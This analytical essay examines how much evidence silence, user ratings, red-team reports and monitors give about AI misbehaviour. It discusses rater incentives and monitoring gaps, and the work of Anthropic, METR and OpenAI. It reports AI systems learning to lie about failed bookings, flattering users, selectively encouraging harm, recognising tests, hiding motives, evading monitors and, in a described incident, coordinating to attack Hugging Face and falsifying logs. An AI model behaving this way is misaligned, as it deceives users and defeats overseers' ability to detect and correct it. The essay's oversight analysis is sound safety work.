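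Evidence that people rate selectively predates chatbots. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's online radio service. Of these, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and 37% songs they felt neutral about. The users then rated ten randomly chosen songs, and high ratings were many times rarer than among the ratings they had chosen to give. Part of this gap arose because the service let users influence which songs it played.

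*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, and the model learned to reward flattery.

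Implicit feedback has the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) observes that people often copy a useful answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. A developer who treats copying as the measure of approval will undervalue good conversation.

### What paid raters lose by objecting

Paid raters judge every answer they see, so missing ratings are less of a problem. But depending on how they are paid, pointing out a fault can lower their earnings.

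Suppose a rater earns $1 for each pair of answers she compares, and each comparison takes three minutes. Explaining that one answer cites an invented court case takes another three minutes. If she isn't paid extra for the explanation, it costs her the $1 she could have earned by comparing another pair.

A bonus for agreeing with other raters adds to what an honest choice costs her. Suppose she gets 20 cents whenever her choice matches the majority, and the answer with the invented case is the more polished one. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that most of the others will notice the problem, her expected bonus is 4 cents for choosing the honest answer and 16 cents for choosing the polished one. Raters therefore lose the most by answering honestly when they notice something that few others would. A quality score based on agreement has the same effect if she could lose the job over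 a low score.

There is some evidence that such incentives exist:

- **Piece rates.** In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), external raters were paid per conversation and internal ones by the hour. The researchers thought that the first arrangement encouraged quantity, possibly at the expense of quality.
- **Speed targets.** *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of companies that label data, describes workers chasing an ever-increasing target rate.
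- **Agreement.** For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate quality-control team could exclude raters for low agreement with others. It excluded one, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. This doesn't tell us whether the rule made the other 46 raters more cautious about disagreeing.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on rater agreement, warns that flat pay per task rewards speed over accuracy, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters in a hurry may all rely on the same superficial cue, such as length. It also reports that bonuses for accuracy can improve raters' work, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. None of these works measured how many faults raters noticed but didn't report.

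Raters sometimes have doubts that their ratings don't show. A Guardian report reproduced by Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, says that ten people who trained Google's AI were disillusioned, partly because they faced ever tighter deadlines and felt the product wasn't safe. According to Android Authority, raters of Google's Gemini were told under a policy change to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and to add a note about their lack of knowledge. Those notes would have no effect on a model trained only on the ratings. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers using such datasets can usually see the prompt, the answers, the rater's choice and often the time. They can't tell from these whether the rater had doubts.

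Developers have good reasons to remove careless raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who consistently disagrees with her colleagues without contradicting herself may have noticed something they missed.

Requiring raters to agree may not produce a better reward model. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair of chatbot replies. They trained one model only on unanimous judgments and another on one randomly chosen rater's judgment of each pair. Both models were right about 71% of the time when tested on unanimous cases. The raters judged how engaging the replies were, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

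### From simulated users to real products

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulations how far training on user approval could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained Llama model and had other AI models play the users and rate its replies.

In one setup, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage the behavior, while giving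 everyone else appropriate advice. Complaints wouldn't reveal this, because 98% of users would see nothing wrong and the rest would be pleased.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setup but improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setup the assistant stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

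The study involved no real users, and its authors call one of the setups unrealistic. Later work with real users confirms the basic mechanism. Meta's thumbs-up model rewarded flattery, and Cursor's model learned to avoid penalties by producing failures that weren't counted. Neither case involved anything like a chatbot encouraging drug abuse in selected users. This is only weak evidence that such behavior doesn't happen, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it in the simulations.

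Other work qualifies the idea that human feedback generally teaches flattery. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people preferred such answers in three datasets. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points for crowdworkers, 8.6 for users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 for raters recruited in five countries to represent diverse values. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

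These averages don't show how much the gap varied between datasets when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. It was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 among the international raters. The datasets differ in many ways, but these results suggest that ratings from ordinary users may be riskier to train on than those from paid raters.

Training on a modest preference can have a large effect. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. After the strongest training on hearts, the chatbot used the word about four times as often, and sometimes said goodbye in every message.

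### Whether other signals can keep ratings safe

Many developers would reply that ratings are a problem only when training relies on them too much. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users know things about their own needs that no rater does. Ratings could be useful without dominating training if developers combined them with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

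Han and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards but different weights on the predicted chance of a heart. They then gave the versions to real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

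The middle version supports the defense fairly well, because users liked it more and it lost little helpfulness. But safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Across ten earlier models, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. The prediction was therefore reliable for users' reactions, but it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

One of Nie and colleagues' updates scored unusually well with a reward model trained on user conversations but made real users less engaged. Nie and colleagues now treat very high scores as a warning, and they use predicted thumbs-up only to help choose among sample answers for training, no longer as a direct reward. Later versions did better, but they judged success mainly by engagement. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also increased engagement in its A/B test, where users were more likely to return daily,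 so engagement can't show that a chatbot has stopped flattering people.

In the invented spying case, a second signal has to make refusal score better than both open and disguised help. Suppose the developer adds an automated checker and a penalty of 1 for each violation it catches. If the checker catches half of the cases in which the chatbot helps openly, the average total penalty is 0.52 for helping and 0.20 for refusing, so training favors refusal. But suppose the chatbot sometimes gives the same help as "advice on backing up a shared phone", which the checker catches only 5% of the time. The average total penalty for this disguised help is 0.07, so training favors it over refusal. The developer would have to raise the checker's penalty above 3.6 to make refusal the better choice, and each false alarm would then carry that higher penalty too.

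Ratings are therefore fairly safe to train on when another signal reliably detects the faults that users miss or enjoy, and has enough influence to outweigh their approval. Tests for sycophancy, which OpenAI promised to add to its launch process, could serve as that signal for flattery. OpenAI also said it would block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good.

A developer can also keep some feedback out of training so that it remains a fair measure of the model's behavior. Written complaints are imperfect for this, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably draw fewer complaints whether or not it behaves better. Expert reviews of randomly chosen conversations work better, since they don't depend on whether the user was pleased.

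## Red-team reports and monitoring systems that find nothing

Developers also pay people to search for misbehavior, both before a release and while a system is in use. When a red team looks for a fault and doesn't find it, that is usually better evidence that the fault is absent than silence from users who weren't looking. How much better depends on how likely the team was to find the fault if it existed, which we can't judge from a bare statement that the team found no problems.

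### What a red team needs to disclose

Suppose two teams test the same coding agent, and each reports finding no case in which the agent hid a failure from its user.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| What they searched for | Anything harmful | Hidden failures in programming tasks |
| Access | The public product | The agent's full record of commands and reasoning |
| Effort | Two people for three days | Six people for six weeks |
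| Skill | Experienced chatbot users | Programmers who have tested other agents |
| Publication | The developer can delete findings | The developer can delete only trade secrets, and the team says where |
| Known faults caught | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

*Invented example.*

The last row comes from a check in which the developer gave each team versions of the agent with ten known faults. If the teams catch real faults at the same rates as in this check and raise no false alarms, a clean report multiplies the odds of a hidden fault by 0.9 for Team A and by 0.2 for Team B. Someone who put the chance of such a fault at 20% would lower it to about 18% after reading Team A's report and to about 5% after Team B's.

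The other rows help readers judge whether those rates apply to the faults they care about. Team A, for example, may have spent its three days asking for bomb recipes, and it couldn't see the agent's commands. Even Team B's score is a rough guide, because catching eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

The known faults may also be too easy to find. Anthropic tested its auditing methods on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and its auditors caught the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, found this unsurprising in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) because the planted behaviors were broad, common and easy to trigger. METR was unsure whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misbehavior. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026),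 a monthly summary of research, gives some reason for doubt. It describes a benchmark from the research group Redwood Research in which auditors missed sabotage in AI research code.

Publication terms matter because a developer may be able to change what readers see. Suppose a fault exists and Team B has an 80% chance of finding it. If nobody can alter the report, there is a 20% chance that readers will see a clean one. If the developer would secretly delete that finding half the time, the chance rises to 60%. If the developer hires five teams as good as Team B, each of which misses faults independently, and publishes one clean report if it gets any, the chance is 67%. The clean report looks the same in all three cases, but it multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.67 respectively.

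A developer's right to block a red-team report does less harm if there is only one team and the developer can't edit its text. Any clean report that appears then still provides as much evidence as the team's work did. Under the disclosure argument, readers should treat a missing report as suspicious, but they can do this only if they know that someone was writing one.

METR has worked under several kinds of terms. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they state that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that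 METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Because METR disclosed the removal, readers know that they can't check the main grounds for its conclusions.

### When a model recognizes a test

Clean results show how a model behaves in tests. They support a conclusion about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, and a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test.

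How much test recognition matters depends on whether the model recognizes tests one at a time or all together. Suppose a misaligned model recognizes nine tests in ten, at random, and behaves well in those. A developer who runs 1,000 tests learns about as much as from 100 unrecognized ones, and can make up for the loss by running more. But if the tests share a feature, such as an invented company that appears in all of them, the model may recognize every one, and the evidence has the fixed limit that Kaur described. If there is a 40% chance that a misaligned model would recognize every test and behave well, a clean result can't reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 0.4 times their starting value. A developer who started with a 10% probability of misalignment can't get below about 4%, however many tests they run.

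Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, such as a remark that the task seems artificial. Finding none is reassuring only if a model that recognized a test would mention it. METR doubted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would, because the model could have learned during training to tell tests from real use without putting it into words. METR therefore suggested measuring directly how well a model can tell the two apart, ideally after training it to do this as well as possible. A poor score after such training would be much better evidence that the model can't recognize tests than a lack of remarks would be.

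A model can also do well on a test without recognizing that it is being tested, if its training included similar tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

More realistic tests help with both problems. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the new model write its own. According to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot handled a billion messages a day, misbehavior just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times a day. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the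 simulation alongside prepared tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short.

Tests can also be unrealistic because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The model could pass the earlier tests without recognizing them as tests, because they gave it no opportunity to fail in these ways.

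### What a quiet monitor has covered

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads records of what agents do and flags suspicious activity for staff to examine. Its silence covers real use, so the model has less reason to behave differently. But misbehavior can get past a monitoring system at several points:

*s* = share of activity covered × share of cases flagged × share of alerts read × share of those cases that the reader recognizes.

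Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity. The monitor flags 80% of staged cases of misbehavior, staff read half of the alerts, and they recognize 90% of the real problems they read about. As with the reporting chain, each percentage applies to the cases that passed the previous step.

| Situation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The system as described | 32% |
| The monitor covers all activity | 36% |
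| Staff read every alert | 65% |
| Real cases are half as likely to be flagged as staged ones | 16% |

*Invented numbers.*

The company could truthfully announce that its monitor catches 80% of test cases, even though the whole system catches at most 32% of real ones. Hiring people to read the alerts would help more than buying a better monitor.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They had access to the company's internal code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the activity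 of agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. They also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

If misbehavior were equally likely everywhere, even a perfect monitor would have missed between 6% and 25% of individual cases. This matters little for repeated misbehavior, because at 75% coverage the chance that ten independent cases would all go uncovered is about one in a million. But the cases may not be independent, for example if the monitor doesn't cover a particular team's work and the misbehavior occurs only in that kind of work. Gaps in coverage are also more serious if an agent knows where they are.

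Staged tests of monitors can be harder or easier than reality. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing a misaligned model inside Anthropic defeated its monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of agent misbehavior, but decided against it because the behaviors didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. A low score would therefore have been weak evidence about how well the monitors worked.

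Catching a real incident is also evidence that a monitor works, so a week without flags means more from a monitor that has done so than from one that has never flagged anything. For example, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, although the agent wasn't stopped for about another two and a half hours.

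### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has argued in several reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed those reports. Their exchange is probably the best public example of experts disagreeing about how much evidence a lack of observed misbehavior provides.

It began in October 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They made three general claims:

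- Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Silence from overseers is informative if, as claimed, Opus 4 couldn't hide a dangerous motive. Someone who monitored or tested the model should then have seen signs of any such motive. Anthropic argued that deliberate deception could make this claim wrong only if the model had given almost no sign of its motive anywhere people were watching, which Anthropic thought very unlikely.

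METR mostly agreed but thought the argument was stated too confidently. A model might hide a motive without any elaborate plan, because it had learned not to put such thoughts into words. Anthropic had penalized Opus 4 in training when it caught the model cheating to get a better score, which could teach a model either to stop cheating or to avoid revealing it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have put too much weight on the lack of suspicious reasoning.

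METR still agreed that the risk was low, because the model's abilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim of "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy in ways related to sabotage. METR wanted to interview employees to check Anthropic's other answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's, which is only slightly reassuring.

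In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits meant to reveal misaligned behavior. METR worried that the model might have recognized the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment hadn't caught, which suggested that it might have missed more. Clean results alone can't give readers this kind of evidence about a method's sensitivity.

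METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This is good evidence about what the model could do, because many users would have been eager to show off a startling new ability. It is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't quietly undermining research inside Anthropic, because the public couldn't have seen that.

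Public silence mattered even more in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that matters when there are so few responses. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That lack of reports is fairly strong evidence, since a company whose research had suddenly been automated would find it hard to hide and might well want to publicize it.

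Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July 15, including one for internal use only. Anthropic argued that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, citing its experience with earlier models, how it trained the new ones and its alignment assessment. It was less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The limitations it listed include the possibility that models are better at acting covertly, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's claims pointed to a very low risk, but that it rated the risk "low" because of this uncertainty.

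Mowshowitz also objects to the argument that a model would have to consider a harmful plan so often that someone would catch it at least once. That would be right if each occasion had an independent chance of detection. But suppose the monitor always detects 5% of harmful plans and never detects the rest. The chance of catching a given plan is then 5%, however often the model returns to it. Mowshowitz suspects something like this because dangerous misalignment might not look different from the minor kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

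METR's October 2026 review was harsher than its earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, partly because the internal version of the report contained examples, withheld from the public, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

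If Anthropic's methods would have led it to report a low risk whether or not the risk was low, its conclusion is little evidence of low risk (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and METR needed another reason to agree. Its reason was the models' limited abilities, an argument that will stop holding as the models improve. METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper investigation might have found more reassurance or more problems.

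The limits on ability may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. However, METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has also tried to assess risk without waiting for a developer to make the case. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

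METR considered whether AI companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. That approach depends less on silence, because agents can have the means and opportunity even if nobody has ever caught one trying. METR concluded that between February 16 and March 16, agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

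The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, the published report might look the same. Readers can't infer anything from a company's absence, and the four that stayed may have had less to hide.

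METR also says it noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices seem unlikely to have changed them. But because of these choices, the absence of a criticism from the report is weak evidence that METR had none.

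### The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026

A few months later, agents at OpenAI did coordinate without permission during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the main dates and figures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents begin to use an unsanctioned message board |
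| July 11 | Agents begin to attack Hugging Face |
| July 12 | The attack winds down after many agents' runs end |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations |

About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been communicating for more than two days before the attack began, and nobody had stopped them. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended early on July 12.

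The dates of the public announcements come from *The perilous state of frontier AI*. After the first announcement, outsiders still didn't know about most of the incident. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed there were only one or two attacking agents. Anyone who took the early accounts as complete would have underestimated the number of agents by a factor of several hundred. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still listed matters that OpenAI hadn't disclosed on the day the investigations appeared.

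The investigators' access also changed over time. They had planned two days at OpenAI but returned twice, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Automatic logs are normally among the few sources that justify an argument from silence, but only if the agents they record can't alter them.

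Public satisfaction with OpenAI's models could not have ruled this incident out. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so the public had never used it. Tests of single agents might not have revealed the problem either, because hundreds of agents were influencing one another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment can spread between agents while they are in use. It found that Meta's report on its Muse Spark model didn't mention this risk, and that an Anthropic report discussed it but didn't seem to account for it in the overall assessment.

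It is also unclear how long similar behavior had gone unnoticed, because METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants in future, including searching training data for similar episodes. Such a search would help establish whether the problem was new or had existed earlier without anyone looking for it.

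The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own past records. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic found that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and had hacked real websites in three cases. It hadn't noticed until then. Spot checks would probably have missed the hacks, since a random sample of 1,000 of these runs had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. But a sample that size would easily have revealed the internet access, which was present in every run, if a reviewer had thought to check for it.

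### What very large use can show

Developers can fairly reply that no catastrophic sabotage of the kind these reports discuss has come to light in the enormous number of conversations their released models have handled. Real use avoids some of the weaknesses of testing. The tasks are realistic by definition, users try things no red team would think of, and many users enjoy publicizing a dramatic failure. Rein adds that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. We would probably know if today's systems often attempted something dramatic.

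The rule of three shows which kinds of misbehavior this argument covers. Multiplying its upper bound on the rate, 3/(*n* × *s*), by the number of conversations *n* gives a bound on the number of cases:

number of cases ≤ 3/*s*.

If use grows and there are still no reports, that shows misbehavior is rarer per conversation, but the number of cases that could have gone unreported stays the same.

| Misbehavior | Sensitivity | Most cases compatible with no reports |
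|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes a company's database | 30% | 10 |
| A chatbot makes up a court case that a lawyer then cites | 3% | 100 |
| A chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to some groups | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| A model undermines safety research inside its developer | 0% for public users | No limit |

*Invented sensitivities, assuming independent cases and no false alarms.*

When an AI is very widely used, silence is therefore good evidence against conspicuous misbehavior, such as wiping a database. It also puts an upper limit on how often subtle harms occur, but a low rate can still mean many cases. If a chatbot has had ten billion conversations, 300,000 cases of bad medical advice would be only about one in every 33,000 conversations. That rate might reassure a developer comparing its chatbot with a rival, but a health regulator would still want to find the 300,000 people affected.

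## Estimating what goes unreported

A bound such as 3/*s* is only as reliable as the estimate of *s*, which few developers have measured. AI developers can use the methods that ecologists and software engineers have long used to count animals and defects that most observers miss. Each method relies on an assumption about the unreported cases, so it helps to know how far off the answer would be if that assumption were wrong.

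### Planting known faults

Once a developer has measured *s* with planted faults, it can divide the number of real faults that people report by *s* to estimate how many there were:

number of cases ≈ reports / *s*.

Suppose a developer plants 140 harmless faults among the answers that its reviewers check, and they report seven. Their estimated sensitivity is 5%, so if they also reported 50 real faults, there were probably about 1,000. But because seven is a small number, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, which would put the number of real faults between 500 and 2,500. If the developer planted ten times as many faults and the reviewers still reported 5% of them, the range for real faults would narrow to about 800 to 1,300.

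The calculation assumes that the 50 reports are correct and that people report planted faults as often as real ones. If planted faults are twice as easy to spot, people report only 2.5% of real faults, so the 50 reports imply 2,000 real faults.

Researchers who study software inspection have reduced this problem by using real mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four documents that set out what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects. These were mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development, and they were put back before the experiments. An AI developer could similarly reuse faults from its past incidents, but someone eventually noticed all of those faults, so the collection would leave out the ones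 that are hardest to notice.

Sensitivity also depends on when and where a fault occurs. Suppose users reject 100 real dangerous commands. If users catch 13.6% of such commands, the average in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, then agents attempted about 735. If agents mostly attempt them late in long sessions, when testers caught only about 5%, the total is about 2,000.

Developers can't plant dangerous medical advice in conversations with real patients, so this method suits raters, reviewers and analysts better than users.

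### Auditing a random sample

An audit measures misbehavior without relying on reports. The developer draws a random sample of unflagged conversations, and experts examine each one. If they find four faults in 2,000 conversations, the estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.5%. At that rate, ten million unflagged conversations would contain about 20,000 faults, with an interval of about 5,000 to 50,000.

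The audit also provides an estimate of the users' sensitivity. If users correctly reported 400 faults over the same period, their sensitivity was 400 out of about 20,400, or 2%.

When faults are rare, a purely random audit wastes most of its effort on harmless conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a way to sample risky items more often and then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose software labels 10,000 out of a million conversations as risky. Experts check 1,000 of these and find 30 faults, each of which stands for ten. They also check 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one fault, which stands for 990. The estimated total is 300 + 990 = 1,290 faults, more than three quarters of which come from a single conversation. A developer that trusted its labels and checked only the risky conversations would report 300.

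Auditors make mistakes too. If *s* and *f* now stand for the auditors' sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the share of conversations they call faulty is *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f*, just as it was for complaints. In an audit, however, the developer can measure *s* and *f* by giving the auditors conversations with known answers. It can then solve for *m*, the true rate of misbehavior:

*m* = (share called faulty − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

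This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. If auditors call 0.2% of conversations faulty and catch 80% of real faults, the estimator gives the following results.

| Auditors' false-alarm rate | Corrected rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.2% | 0% |
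| 1% | −1.0% |

The negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. False alarms matter more than misses here because nearly all the conversations are harmless, so even a tiny false-alarm rate could account for all four findings. The developer can ask other experts to recheck those four conversations, which would take an afternoon.

Missed faults are harder to deal with, because even careful auditors overlook many of them. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read the same 80 conversations with a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

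### When the auditor is an AI

AI judges can audit far more conversations than people can, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting for a judge's errors becomes unstable if the judge barely beats guessing. If a judge flags 55% of faulty answers and 45% of good ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10. A one-point error in the share of answers flagged therefore shifts the estimated share of faulty answers by ten points.

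The coffee chatbot had an automatic check meant to catch faulty behavior. It flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected the check to these notes. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate when a check reports zero. This is right for their check, whose sensitivity to these defects was close to zero, but too strong as a general rule. If the developer had known that the check caught 20% of faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 would still have put an upper bound of about 15% on the fault rate, by the rule of three.

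The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new material as it did in testing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. In a test on 164 pairs, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the test pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the rates were the same for those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends testing the judge on a sample drawn the same way as the audit sample. Otherwise a developer might test it on easy examples and then apply the error rates to hard ones.

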